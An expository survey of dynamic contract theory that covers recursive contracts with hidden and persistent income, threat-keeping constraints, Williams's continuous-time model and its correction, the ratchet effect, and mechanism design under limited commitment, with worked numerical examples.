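P(v) is the lowest cost of honouring a promise of *v*. P appears on both sides of its equation, so a computer can start with a guess for P, solve the one-year problem, use the answer as the next guess, and repeat until the function stops changing. To run the contract, the principal then looks up the best transfers and promises for the current *v*, hears the report, and moves to the promise that goes with it. Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016) point out in *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets* that he can do this after any record without knowing what he would have done after the others.

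Suppose income is either 0 or 16 and utility is the square root of consumption. The contract pays 9 to an agent who reports 0 and nothing to one who reports 16. An honest agent gets a utility of 3 if her income is low and 4 if it is high. If she has 16 and reports 0, she consumes 25 and gets 5. Lying gains her 1 today, so α times the utility promised after a high report must exceed α times the utility promised after a low one by at least 1. She can claim the insurance payment in any period, but each claim reduces her promised future utility.

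The truth-telling constraint compares honesty with a single lie, which is enough by the one-shot deviation principle. A contract without an end date also needs a check that the principal delivers the utility he promises. Otherwise, he could satisfy both constraints every year while his promises fell towards minus infinity faster than discounting shrank them. Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina compare this to a Ponzi scheme. Golosov and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the agent's utility is bounded.

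### Why one number is enough

In the truth-telling constraint, an agent who reports ωⱼ receives the same promised utility wⱼ from future periods whether or not the report was true. This is correct only because income is independent over time. An agent who had 16 and reported 0 faces the same odds next year as one who really had 0, so the rest of the contract is worth the same to both. Her report also gives the principal no reason to revise his forecast of her next income.

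In one of Golosov and colleagues' examples, utility is logarithmic and the agent's private information is how much she currently needs to consume. Her promised utility then changes each year by an amount that depends only on that year's report. After ten years, it depends on how many times she made each report, not their order. Thomas and Worrall had found the same result in their model of hidden income.

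They also confirmed a result that goes back to Green. Under the optimal contract, almost every agent's consumption eventually falls towards its lower limit while a shrinking minority consumes nearly everything, which economists call immiseration. It happens because changing an agent's utility by a given amount takes less consumption when she is poor. With square-root utility, raising her utility from 1 to 2 takes 3 more units of consumption, while raising it from 4 to 5 takes 9. If the principal lets her become poor, he can reward and penalize her later with smaller changes in consumption, which lets him insure her better in the early years.

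Many economists find it perverse that a plan designed to be efficient at the outset ends in destitution. The result depends on how low the principal may let promised utility fall. Golosov and colleagues show that if the principal must keep promised utility between fixed limits, agents who reach the bottom can recover, and the distribution of utility stabilizes.

### A liar with better prospects

In practice, incomes tend to persist, so someone who earned a lot this year will probably earn a lot next year, even if she told her insurer that she had earned nothing. She and an honest agent who made the same reports then expect different future incomes, so the rest of the contract is no longer worth the same to both.

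The incomes are again 0 and 16, but each now persists into the next year with probability 3/4 and otherwise switches to the other. The contract lasts two years, without discounting. As before, the first-year transfer is 9 after a report of 0 and nothing after a report of 16. The principal considers two second-year schemes for an agent who reported 0 in the first year. One pays her 9 regardless. The other rewards recovery, paying 4 if her income is still 0 and 48 if it has risen to 16. The table gives her second-year utility.

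| Scheme after a report of 0 | If she then has 0 | If she then has 16 | Expected by an honest agent | Expected by a liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Recovery bonus | 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The honest agent had 0, so she has a 1/4 chance of collecting the bonus, while the liar actually had 16, so her chance is 3/4.

Suppose that an agent who reports 16 in the first year can expect a utility of 6 in the second. (The principal can arrange this by paying her 9 if her income falls to 0 and 33 if it stays at 16, which gives her a utility of 3 or 7.) An agent with 16 then gets 4 + 6 = 10 if she is honest. If she lies, she gets 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 under the flat payment and 5 + 6.5 = 11.5 under the bonus. So she is honest under the flat payment and lies under the bonus, although an honest low-income agent can expect a second-year utility of 3.5 under either. A principal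 who records only that 3.5 therefore cannot tell whether a contract deters the lie.

If income were independent over time, this could not happen. With even odds every year, the flat payment would be worth 4 to both agents and the bonus scheme would be worth 5 to both. Any two schemes worth the same to the honest agent would also be worth the same to the liar.

### Promises to people who should not exist

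The remedy is to record the liar's payoff as well. Phelan's *Recursive Optimal Mechanisms With History-Dependent, Privately-Observed Shocks* extended Spear and Srivastava's method to persistent shocks by adding to the numbers the contract tracks. Later writers use the version in Phelan and Fernandes's *A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence* (1999), published in a journal in 2000.

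Let f_ik be the probability that income ω_k follows income ωᵢ. For an agent who reported some income last year, let v(i) be the utility the contract now owes her if her true income last year was ωᵢ. If the report was true, v(i) is an ordinary promise. For every other *i* it is the payoff of someone who lied. Likewise, wⱼ(i) is what the contract will owe next year to an agent who reports ωⱼ now when she really has ωᵢ. In the notation of hidden income, the constraints become:

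Promise-keeping and threat-keeping: v(i) = Σ_k f_ik [ U(ω_k + c_k) + α w_k(k) ], for every i

Truth-telling: U(ωᵢ + cᵢ) + α wᵢ(i) ≥ U(ωᵢ + cⱼ) + α wⱼ(i), for every i and every j < i

The first line contains one equation for each income the agent might have had last year. The equation for the income she reported is the old promise-keeping constraint, and the rest are threat-keeping constraints. The equations differ only in their probabilities. They all use the same transfers and future promises because the principal cannot tell an honest agent from a liar.

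In the example, honesty in the first year requires that a liar expect no more than 5 in the second. Suppose the principal promises the honest agent 3.5 and sets the liar's payoff at 4.5. If *a* and *b* are the second-year utilities with incomes of 0 and 16, he must choose them so that

3.5 = ¾a + ¼b and 4.5 = ¼a + ¾b.

The only solution is *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, which is the flat payment. The second equation rules out the bonus.

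No agent ever collects the 4.5, since nobody lies in equilibrium, but the principal must still design the second year to honour it. In longer contracts this can be expensive. In this example the flat payment is also the cheaper scheme, at 9 against an expected 15 for the bonus, but that is because the second year is the last. When more years remain, the cheapest way to keep the promise to an honest agent generally leaves a liar with more than the principal would like. Once he had heard the report, the principal would want to switch to that cheapest scheme, because the threat could no longer affect what the agent reported. His commitment prevents him from switching. Phelan notes that optimal mechanisms with persistent shocks will in general be inefficient after the fact.

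The threat-keeping equation also assumes that the liar will be honest in the second year. This is safe because income follows a Markov process, so the odds for next year depend only on this year's income. Once a former liar learns that her second-year income is 16, she has the same prospects and faces the same choice as an honest agent with 16, so the same constraint keeps both honest. Unlike the supplier who lied about her machine, this agent reports everything relevant again each year. Golosov and colleagues prove that checking single lies is still enough with persistent shocks if the contract is finite or utility is bounded.

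### The price of persistence

A contract can also index promised utility by today's income instead of last year's. It then records the utility promised to the agent for each income she might have now, assuming that she is honest from now on. In the example, the flat scheme is the pair (3, 5) when indexed this way and (3.5, 4.5) in Phelan and Fernandes's version, and the transition probabilities convert one pair into the other. Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina index by current income and also keep track of the last report, which the principal needs to forecast his costs.

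This form makes it easy to see what the principal must pay for honesty. With two incomes, L and H, the truth-telling constraint becomes

v_H − v_L ≥ [ U(ω_H + c_L) − U(ω_L + c_L) ] + α [ w_L(H) − w_L(L) ].

The left side is how much more the contract must give an agent with high income than one with low income. The first bracket arises because she knows her current income, and would be there even without persistence. The second arises because she knows her prospects are better than her report implies. In the first year of the example, the low-income agent gets 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 in total and the high-income agent gets 10, a gap of 3.5. The first bracket is 5 − 3 = 2. The second is 1 under the flat payment and 3 under the bonus, so the required gap is 3 under the flat payment and 5 under the bonus. The actual gap of 3.5 is therefore large enough under the flat payment but too small under the bonus.

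The principal cannot promise a high-income agent less than a low-income one, because she would report a low income and do better. He therefore has to find out which combinations of promises are feasible before he can search for the best. A method that Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti published in 1990 starts with a set that is certainly too large, discards every combination that no choice of transfers and remaining promises can deliver, and repeats until no more can be discarded. In Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina's infinite-horizon model with two positively correlated incomes, a pair is feasible if and only if v_H is above v_L.

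The method becomes impractical when there are many possible incomes. With fifty, the contract must track fifty numbers besides the last report, and a grid with only ten values for each would have 10⁵⁰ points. *Computing Dynamic Optimal Mechanisms When Hidden Types Are Markov* (Fukushima and Waki, 2011) identifies a class of models that avoids this problem. Suppose next year's income is always drawn from either a good distribution or a bad one, and this year's income affects only the odds between the two. A liar's prospects then differ from an honest agent's only in those odds, so two numbers are enough even with fifty possible incomes. In general, the contract needs as many numbers as there are underlying distributions.

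### Hidden income and hidden actions together

In all these models, the agent's income changes by chance, but a farmer's income next year also depends on how much of this year's harvest she plants. If she hides part of the harvest, she can plant more than the principal thinks she has, or eat it and plant less. The principal therefore has to deter joint deviations in reporting and planting.

Doepke and Townsend (2006) gave a general method for such problems in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Hidden Income and Hidden Actions*. They start with a mechanism that allows arbitrary communication and lotteries, and reduce it to a direct mechanism with a vector of promised utilities. The standard approach then requires a very large number of constraints. Suppose the farmer misreports her harvest and then receives one of ten possible transfers and one of three possible recommendations about planting.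 For each of the thirty combinations, she can choose among three actions. A single false report therefore gives her 3³⁰ possible plans, or about 206 trillion, and the truth-telling constraint has to cover them all.

Doepke and Townsend's solution was to add upper bounds on what a liar can get. For each transfer τ and recommendation *a* that might follow a given lie, the principal chooses a number B(τ, a). The conditions are then:

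- for every τ, *a* and action *â*, the liar's payoff from taking *â* after τ and *a*, weighted by the probability of receiving τ and *a*, is at most B(τ, a);
- the sum of all the B(τ, a) is at most what the agent would get by telling the truth.

The first condition contains 30 × 3 = 90 inequalities and the second contains one. Together they rule out all 206 trillion plans, because whatever the farmer does after each combination, her total payoff cannot exceed the sum of the bounds. They still allow every contract that the original constraints allowed, since the principal can always set each bound equal to the liar's best payoff at that point. The method adds 30 unknowns. If the farmer takes several actions in turn, such as planting and later weeding, it requires a layer of bounds for each stage.

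The bounds serve the same purpose as the second announcement in Townsend's 1988 contract, but the agent never has to confess an earlier lie. An earlier version of the paper, Doepke and Townsend (2002), applied the method to credit insurance for banks that make risky loans. The optimal contract could combine public reserves, despite their low return, with a partial guarantee of the banks' credit.

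### Williams's contract and its correction

Williams (2011), in *Persistent Private Information*, moved the insurance problem into continuous time. The agent's income *b* follows

db = (μ − λb) dt + σ dW,

where *W* is a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The parameter λ measures how strongly income is pulled back towards its average. An extra dollar of income today means e^(−λt) extra dollars after *t* years. If λ is 0.05, half the effect is gone after about fourteen years, and if λ is zero the shock is permanent. Utility is −e^(−θc), so the agent's aversion to a given risk does not depend on how rich she is.

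With a continuum of incomes, a separate threat for each would mean infinitely many numbers. Williams tracked two besides the report itself. One is promised utility, and the other is marginal promised utility, which measures how much more the contract would be worth to the agent if her true income were slightly higher than she reported. Up to a sign, it equals

E [ ∫ e^(−(ρ+λ)(s−t)) u′(c_s) ds ],

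where the integral runs from the present date *t* onwards and ρ is the discount rate. Each future dollar is worth u′(c_s) to her, and λ enters as additional discounting because the income advantage fades. For small lies, this slope does the work of the whole list of threats. Large lies need a separate check.

Williams then solved for a contract and found the reverse of immiseration. In the long run, the agent's consumption grows without limit and her utility approaches its upper bound. He attributed the difference from earlier models to persistence and continuous time. The paper was influential, and other authors repeated this explanation. An earlier version, Williams (2008), had also concluded that private information causes larger losses when income is more persistent.

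Bloedel, Krishna and Strulovici (2023), in *Persistent Private Information Revisited*, found that the contract is not optimal unless shocks are exactly permanent. Under the contract, the agent consumes what she would if she had no insurance and saved and borrowed at the market interest rate. People without insurance build up precautionary savings and consume more and more over time, which explains why the agent does well in the long run. Earlier work had shown that a principal can usually do better than this.

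He can do so by acting as the agent's bank and taxing the interest on her savings. If she earns interest at rate *r*, each extra dollar of income raises her consumption by r/(r + λ). Suppose the market rate, which equals ρ, and λ are both 0.05. Without a tax, an extra dollar of income raises her consumption by 50 cents. A 20 per cent tax lowers *r* to 0.04 and the response to about 44 cents, so she bears less risk. The tax also distorts the timing of her consumption, but for a small tax this loss is negligible compared with the gain, so some tax is worthwhile whenever λ is positive. When λ is zero, consumption responds one for one at any interest rate, so the tax achieves nothing and Williams's contract is optimal. His contract is also optimal in a different model, where the agent can escape the tax by saving secretly at the market rate.

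Williams's mistake was in the initial ratio of marginal promised utility to promised utility, which his equations left open. He solved for the principal's cost numerically, plotted it for particular parameters, and read the best ratio off the graph. The true optimum is lower. From the value he chose, the ratio never changes, so the contract depends on promised utility alone. This differs from the rest of the literature on persistent information, in which one number is typically not enough.

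Williams assumed that the agent cannot overstate her income, but his proofs required that she never overstate a *change* in it. If she has been hiding 5 out of an income of 20, the stated assumption lets her go back to reporting all of it. The stricter one used in the proofs allows the hidden amount only to stay the same or grow, so an agent who has lied can never report truthfully again. This rules out one-shot deviations, which almost every other analysis of dynamic incentives relies on.

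He also put no limit on how fast the hidden amount could grow over an infinite horizon. When λ is positive, an agent can start with a small lie, increase it at a rate faster than ρ, and so consume more at every date than if she had been honest. The contract was therefore not incentive compatible under its own assumptions. Bloedel, Krishna and Strulovici made honesty optimal again by limiting the growth of the lies, much as lenders forbid borrowers to roll over their debts forever. With that limit, they dropped the restriction on overstating and showed that an agent who has lied does best to return to the truth immediately.

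These corrections remove most of the case against immiseration. Bloedel, Krishna and Strulovici found that the best taxed-savings contract leads to immiseration when shocks fade quickly and to ever-rising consumption when they fade slowly. But under regularity conditions, that contract is not fully optimal when λ is positive, and they left finding the full optimum as an open problem.

The strongest evidence on the long run comes from discrete-time models. Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina prove that the optimal contract always leads to immiseration when there are finitely many income levels and any of them can follow any other. Their proof imposes the truth-telling constraints for large lies as well as small ones. If incomes are positively correlated over time, the stakes of each report also grow. When two agents have identical records until their incomes differ in some year, the resulting gap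 in their welfare is larger the later that year is, and it has no upper limit. In their numerical examples with two income levels, greater persistence speeds up immiseration and raises inequality. The order of good and bad years also matters, unlike when incomes are independent.

The theorem does not cover Williams's model, but models it does cover can approximate his arbitrarily closely, so immiseration probably holds in his model too whenever λ is positive. Continuous time is unlikely to prevent immiseration, because Yuzhe Zhang found it in a continuous-time model with two types in 2009. Permanent shocks remain an exception. An agent whose income never reverts knows so much more than the principal about her entire future that, under essentially any contract that deters small lies, she is indifferent between almost all her possible reports, and the principal cannot get any useful information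 from her.

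## Principals who cannot bind themselves, 1987 to 2022

Phelan's insurer would often like to change the terms after hearing the agent's report, and only his commitment stops him. Many principals can commit only for the current period. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, give the example of a government that cannot bind its successors. They add that contracts are costly to write and the future is hard to foresee, so someone usually keeps discretion over later terms.

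A principal who cannot bind himself is a player in the game. In every period he makes the offer that suits him best given his current beliefs about the agent, and the agent knows that he will. Unlike a committed principal, he chooses his offer anew even after the agent does something unexpected, so his beliefs matter after every history, including those that should never occur in equilibrium.

The principal can also use what the agent reveals against her. If good performance today brings tougher terms tomorrow, she has a reason to hide how good she is. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The idea comes from central planning. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole note in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that the planner typically revises a firm's incentive scheme in light of its performance. Laffont and Tirole pass on a story about garment workers at Levi's who hid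 finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

### A rental over two periods

A seller rents out a machine for two periods. The buyer values its use at 2 per period with probability 4/5 and at 1 per period otherwise. Her value is the same in both periods, and only she knows it. Neither side discounts the future, and the machine costs the seller nothing to provide.

If the seller can commit, he announces a price of 2 for each period. The high-value buyer pays 4 in total, so he expects 4/5 × 4 = 3.2. A price of 1 in both periods would bring him only 2. A more complex contract doesn't help. Suppose he lets a low-value buyer use the machine for one period, for which she pays at most 1. A high-value buyer could claim to be low-value and get a surplus of at least 1 from the same deal, so the seller has to leave her at least that much to stop her from lying. High-value buyers are four times as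 common, so on average he loses at least four times what he gains.

Without commitment, the analysis starts with the second period. Let μ be the probability that the seller then assigns to the high value. A price of 2 earns him 2μ and a price of 1 earns him 1. He therefore charges 2 if μ > 1/2 and 1 if μ < 1/2, and he is indifferent if μ = 1/2.

Now suppose he asks a price *p* between 1 and 2 in the first period. A low-value buyer refuses, because she would lose by accepting and no later price will ever be below 1 to make up for it. Anyone who accepts must therefore have the high value and will face a price of 2 next time. So a high-value buyer gets 2 − *p* by accepting. What she gets by refusing depends on what the seller makes of a refusal:

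- If she always accepted, a refusal would prove that the buyer had the low value. The next price would be 1, and refusing would give her 1, which is more than 2 − *p*.
- If she always refused, a refusal would tell the seller nothing. He would keep μ at 4/5 and charge 2, and refusing would give her 0, which is less than 2 − *p*.

In equilibrium she must therefore do each some of the time, which requires her to be indifferent. That happens only if the seller randomises his second price, and he will do so only if μ is exactly 1/2. If she refuses with probability *r*, Bayes' rule gives

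μ = (4/5)r / [ (4/5)r + 1/5 ] = 1/2, so r = 1/4.

The buyer accepts with probability 3/4. If she refuses, the seller then charges 1 with probability 2 − *p* and 2 otherwise, so refusing is worth 2 − *p* to her, the same as accepting.

An acceptance has probability 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5 and earns the seller *p* now and 2 later. A refusal has probability 2/5 and earns him 1. His total is 0.6(*p* + 2) + 0.4 = 1.6 + 0.6*p*, which rises to 2.8 as *p* approaches 2. At a price of exactly 2, the same mixing is still an equilibrium, with a second price of 2 after a refusal. If he starts at 1 instead, everyone can accept, so he learns nothing and charges 2 in the second period, for a total of 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. No one accepts a first price above 2, so he earns only 1.6. Posted prices therefore earn him at most 2.8.

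The seller earns 0.4 less than he would if he could commit, and the buyer doesn't gain what he loses. When *p* is 2, she gets no surplus, whatever her value. The 0.4 is lost because one time in five a buyer who values the machine at 2 goes without it in the first period.

A longer relationship makes the seller worse off. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole analysed rentals of this kind in 1988. *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) summarises their finding that both types of buyer end up renting in every period once the parties are patient enough. That outcome is efficient, but a seller who could commit would choose it only if low values were common. In the example, he would choose it if the probability of the high value were 1/2 or less. He would then charge 1 in both periods even with commitment, so being unable to commit would cost him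 nothing.

### The regulated firm

Laffont and Tirole studied a firm that must carry out a project in each of two periods, at a cost of

c = β − e.

The parameter β measures how inefficient the firm is, and *e* is its manager's effort to cut costs. The regulator sees only the cost, reimburses it, and pays a transfer *s* on top. The manager's payoff is *s* − ψ(*e*), where ψ is the disutility of effort, which rises ever more steeply as effort increases. The firm can quit at any time and get zero.

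A regulator who can commit offers the best one-period scheme in both periods, ignoring in the second what he learned in the first. Under a standard condition on the distribution of β, that scheme leads each type of firm to choose a different cost. Laffont and Tirole proved that without commitment, when β can lie anywhere in an interval, no first-period scheme can fully separate the types in this way.

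To see why, suppose that a scheme did. The regulator would know β exactly after the first period and would leave the firm with no profit in the second. Let g(b) be the first-period profit of a firm whose true type is β if it produces at the cost meant for type *b*, and let δ be the discount factor. The firm can shade the truth in either direction:

- It can pose as slightly less efficient, as β + dβ. The regulator then sets second-period terms that would give such a firm exactly zero. The true firm can meet them with dβ less effort, which is worth dβ to its manager. To deter this, the scheme needs g(β) ≥ g(β + dβ) + δdβ, so *g* must fall at β at a rate of at least δ.
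- It can pose as slightly more efficient, as β − dβ. The second-period terms will be too harsh for it, but it can quit and get zero, which is all that an honest firm would get. The scheme therefore needs g(β) ≥ g(β − dβ), so *g* must not fall at β.

No function can meet both conditions, because the agent can quit. In signalling models such as Michael Spence's, a type that gains by being mistaken for its neighbour on one side loses equally by being mistaken for its neighbour on the other, and a separating scheme can balance the two. Here the agent can avoid the loss by quitting, so there is nothing to balance against the gain.

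With only a few types, separation is sometimes possible, but the principal has to pay the efficient type generously in the first period to make up for the harsh terms that follow. This attracts the inefficient type, who can accept the generous contract and quit before the harsh terms begin. Gerardi and Maestri call this strategy "take the money and run". It is a joint deviation, since choosing the efficient type's contract is profitable for the inefficient type only if it quits later.

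The rental example sits right at the edge of this problem. Let the second period be *k* times as long as the first, and suppose the seller wants the two types to make different choices for certain. In the first period the high-value buyer gets the machine with probability q_H and pays x_H, and the low-value buyer gets it with probability q_L and pays x_L. A high-value buyer who poses as low-value will pay *k* for a second period that she values at 2*k*, a gain of *k*. A low-value buyer who poses as high-value will face a price of 2*k*, and walks away. To keep both honest, the seller needs

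2q_H − x_H ≥ 2q_L − x_L + k and q_L − x_L ≥ q_H − x_H.

Adding the two inequalities gives q_H − q_L ≥ *k*. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so separation is impossible when *k* is above 1. If *k* is 2, for instance, the seller would have to give the high-value buyer the first period free, but the low-value buyer would take the free period too and decline the rest. When *k* is 1, as in the original example, separation is just possible. The seller charges 1 in the first period, only the high-value buyer accepts, and the seller earns 4/5 × 3 + 1/5 × 1 = 2.6, which is less than the 2.8 he earns when the high-value buyer mixes.

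The regulator's problem is complicated even with only two types. In a companion paper, *Comparative statics of the optimal dynamic incentive contract*, Laffont and Tirole (1987) solved that case and found that each type may be tempted to imitate the other, whereas in a single period only the efficient type is tempted. In some equilibria, both types randomise between two costs.

Laffont and Tirole found that when there is a continuum of types that differ only a little, the regulator must accept a great deal of pooling, meaning that different types produce at the same cost. He either sets a nearly uniform cost target or relies on an equilibrium in which firms' choices switch back and forth infinitely often as β rises. They suspected that a single target is best but could not prove it. Under such a target, the efficient firms need little effort, while the least efficient ones work harder than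 they would if the regulator knew everything.

Gerardi and Maestri extended the analysis to a firm and a worker who may stay together forever. When both are very patient, only two outcomes remain. If the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm offers one contract that either type will accept and never learns which type she is. If she is likely to be productive, it offers a contract that only a productive worker will take, and an unproductive one leaves immediately. These results assume that a worker who rejects an offer cannot be rehired. If she can be, many more outcomes become equilibria, including some in which the firm earns almost as much as it would with commitment.

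### Honesty some of the time

The proof of the revelation principle relies on a mediator who hears the truth and then does what the original mechanism would have done. The seller of rentals cannot act as that mediator, because if the buyer honestly tells him that her value is 1, he will charge her 1 in the second period. In the mixed equilibrium he would have stayed unsure and charged 2. If the buyer always reports her value honestly and directly to him, he can earn at most 2.6.

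Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed how much of the principle still holds when there is one agent. The principal can still use a direct mechanism, and telling the truth can still be an optimal strategy for the agent, but she may not do it with probability one. In the rental example, the seller asks the buyer for her value, rents her the machine at a price of 2 if she says 2, and doesn't rent it to her this period if she says 1. The high-value buyer is indifferent between the two answers, so both are optimal for her, and she tells the truth three times in four.

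This made finding the best contract a well-defined but laborious optimisation problem. The principal must solve for the agent's mixing probabilities along with the contract, and he can't tell in advance which incentive constraints will matter. The result also depends on there being a single agent. Evans and Reiche, in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, recall that Bester and Strausz had found a counterexample with several agents, only one of whom had private information. They show that allowing payments between the parties at the outset restores the result in that setting, but not when more than one agent has private information.

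### Garbling the report

A principal who is better off not knowing everything can arrange to learn less. Bester and Strausz (2003), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, put a communication device between the principal and the agent. The agent reports privately to the device, which sends the principal a message that may differ from the report. The principal commits to the probability of each message given each report and to the payments attached to each message, but he remains free to act on the message as he likes.

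In their example, an employer pays a wage *w* and then chooses how fast the worker must work. The worker is one of two equally likely types. At speed *y*, type 1 produces 10y − y² and bears a cost of y²/5, while type 2 produces 10y − y²/4 and bears a cost of y²/6. The employer would like type 2 to work faster, but he chooses the speed only after hearing the worker's message. The table compares the best contract that uses direct reports to the best contract that uses a noisy device.

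| | Direct reports | Noisy device |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that type 1 produces message 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Chance that type 2 produces message 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed after message 1 and message 2 | 5 and 10 | 5 and 13.27 |
| Wage after message 1 and message 2 | 5 and 20 | 6.02 and 31.20 |
| Employer's expected payoff | 27.50 | 28.70 |

With direct reports, type 1 chooses the message herself, so she will mix only if both messages give her the same payoff. Here she gets 5 − 5 = 0 from one and 20 − 20 = 0 from the other. With the device, she gains about 1.02 after message 1 and loses about 4.01 after message 2. She would never choose message 2 herself, but the device sends it one time in five, and she agrees to take part because her expected payoff is zero. An honest report only has to be better for her on average than a false one, so the employer has more contracts to choose from. Bester and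 Strausz also showed that such devices restore the usual shortcut of single-period contract theory. When the types have a natural order, the principal need only check that no type gains by posing as the next one down.

### Posted prices and clearance sales

The same distinction matters when a seller has a single durable good to sell instead of a machine to rent. Buyers who refuse today's price reveal that they place a low value on the good, so the seller will cut the price tomorrow. Buyers who foresee the cut wait for it. Ronald Coase conjectured that a monopolist without commitment loses essentially all his profit this way.

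In 2006 Vasiliki Skreta proved that a seller who cannot bind himself can do no better than to post a price in each period. She allowed him any mechanism in which he sees the buyer's message, let the buyer's value lie anywhere in an interval, and assumed finitely many periods.

Suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that there are two periods. If everyone with a value above *t* buys at once, the second price will be *t*/2. The buyer at the cutoff must be indifferent, so t − p = δ(t − t/2), and the best choice of *t* gives the seller a revenue of

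(2 − δ)² / [ 4(4 − 3δ) ].

Revenue equals 0.25, the commitment payoff, when δ is 0 or 1. When δ is 1, the seller loses nothing by waiting, so he can refuse to sell until the last period, after which he has no chance to cut the price. Revenue is lowest when δ is 2/3, at about 0.222.

Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, returned to this model with devices that hide the buyer's message. They found that when δ is close to 1, a clearance sale can beat every pair of posted prices. In the first period, the seller offers the good at a high price and a chance of getting it at a lower one. Some buyers with fairly high values take the chance and lose. The seller sees only that the good is unsold, so he can't tell these buyers from those who never entered the draw, and he keeps the second-period price higher than he otherwise would. Buyers who enter the draw are not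 indifferent between winning and losing, although they would have to be if the seller could see who had entered, as in Skreta's earlier model.

Doval and Skreta derived this for mechanisms in which the seller holds at most one belief after failing to sell, and they conjecture that more complicated mechanisms would do no better. The advantage is less certain in longer relationships, because a wider choice of mechanisms also gives the seller's future selves more ways to depart from the plan.

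### Beliefs as the output of a mechanism

Bester and Strausz had left open what the device's messages should be when the parties meet repeatedly. The main result of Doval and Skreta's paper, which appeared in *Econometrica* in 2022, is that the messages can always be the principal's own beliefs. In each period their canonical mechanism works as follows:

1. The agent privately reports her type θ.
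2. The device draws a belief μ about her type, with odds β(μ | θ) that depend on the report, and announces it publicly.
3. It then draws the allocation, with odds α(a | μ) that depend on the announced belief alone.

If the device announces μ, then μ must be the belief the principal would form by Bayes' rule, given that the agent reports honestly. The announced beliefs must therefore average to his prior belief, a condition known as Bayes plausibility. Doval and Skreta proved that every PBE outcome of the game in which the principal may offer any mechanism remains a PBE outcome when he may offer only canonical ones. In the canonical game, the agent participates and reports honestly with probability one whenever the principal thinks her type possible.

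The outcome is the same as before, but the buyer of rentals no longer has to randomise. She reports her value honestly, and the device randomises instead. If she reports 2, it sends the message "the value is 2 for certain" with probability 3/4 and "the odds are even" with probability 1/4. If she reports 1, it always sends "the odds are even".

The seller can find this mechanism without working out anyone's mixed strategy. He counts each period of use by a high-value buyer as 2. He counts each period of use by a low-value buyer as 1 − 4 = −3, because it brings in 1 and obliges him to leave 1 to each of the four high-value buyers he meets for every low-value one. He can then price each belief he might induce:

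| Announced chance of a high value | First period | Second period | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rent | charge 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 4/5 | rent | charge 2 | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 |
| 1/2 | don't rent | charge 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 0 | don't rent | charge 1 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

The beliefs must average 4/5. Learning nothing is worth 2.6, and so is learning everything (4/5 × 4 − 1/5 × 3). Announcing certainty with probability 3/5 and even odds with probability 2/5 is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, and no other combination does better. So a noisy device cannot improve on posted prices in the rental example, unlike in the employer's example.

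Doval and Skreta explain the need for noise by comparing limited commitment with hidden actions. Today's principal must manage both the agent, who has private information, and his own future self, whose choices he cannot write into a contract. Myerson's mediator tells each player only as much as will keep that player obedient, and today's principal does the same with his future self.

Myerson's device recommends what the principal should do next. That would work with a known last period, because one could solve backwards from it. In a relationship without an end, each recommendation would have to name a future mechanism, which would itself consist of recommendations about further mechanisms, and so on forever. Using beliefs about a type instead of recommendations avoids this regress.

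Two messages in the original game may lead to the same belief but different continuations. Once the belief and the allocation are known, the choice between those continuations reveals nothing more about the agent, so a public coin toss can determine it. Doval and Skreta therefore add one at the start of each period.

The result extends to types that change over time if they follow a Markov process and each period's payoffs depend only on the current type and allocation. The agent then reports only her current type. In this setting, the theorem preserves the payoffs the parties can achieve, but not necessarily every outcome.

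### Offers and refusals that should never occur

Doval and Skreta show that restricting the principal to canonical mechanisms does not give him extra commitment power, even though it leaves him fewer ways to deviate. Their construction works at every history, including those that follow an offer he would not make in equilibrium, so any gain from another mechanism is also available from a canonical one. They point out that in work on competing principals, similar arguments often hold on the path of play but fail off it.

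We must also specify what the players believe after an unexpected offer. Gerardi and Maestri require "no signalling what you don't know", which means that the firm does not revise its belief about the worker merely because the firm itself has made an unexpected offer. We used the same rule in the rental calculation, where the seller's belief before the buyer responded was 4/5 for every first price between 1 and 2.

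A refusal by the agent is different, because she does know her type. In the durable-good model every buyer takes part, so a refusal has probability zero and Bayes' rule doesn't apply. Doval and Skreta let the seller conclude that a buyer who refuses has the highest possible value. He then wants to charge that value in the second period, so refusing gets her nothing. As with the inspector's fine, the belief makes the threat credible.

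Their version of PBE lets the principal rule out a type completely and then consider it possible again after the agent deviates. They note that this is the only way it is looser than the consistency requirement of sequential equilibrium in finite games.

When the agent's type is fixed, her earlier lies barely complicate the analysis. She may remember what she told earlier mechanisms, and her later behaviour could depend on it, but those messages don't affect anyone's payoffs and the principal never saw them. If she behaves differently after two messages that leave the same public record, she must be indifferent between the two ways of behaving. Doval and Skreta use this to build an equilibrium with the same outcome in which her behaviour depends only on her type and the public record. Agents restated their earlier shocks to Townsend's computer, but an uncommitted principal gains nothing by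 asking an agent what she said before.

### In the laboratory and in markets

Experiments suggest that people have to learn to anticipate the ratchet effect. In 1999 David Cooper, John Kagel, Wei Lo and Qing Liang Gu reported an experiment in China with students and with managers who had worked under planned targets. One subject played a firm, knew its productivity and chose an output. Another played the planner, saw the output and set an easy or a tough target. At first many productive firms chose outputs that revealed their productivity, and they received the tough target. With experience, more of them produced only as much as an unproductive firm would, which brought play closer to what the theory predicts.

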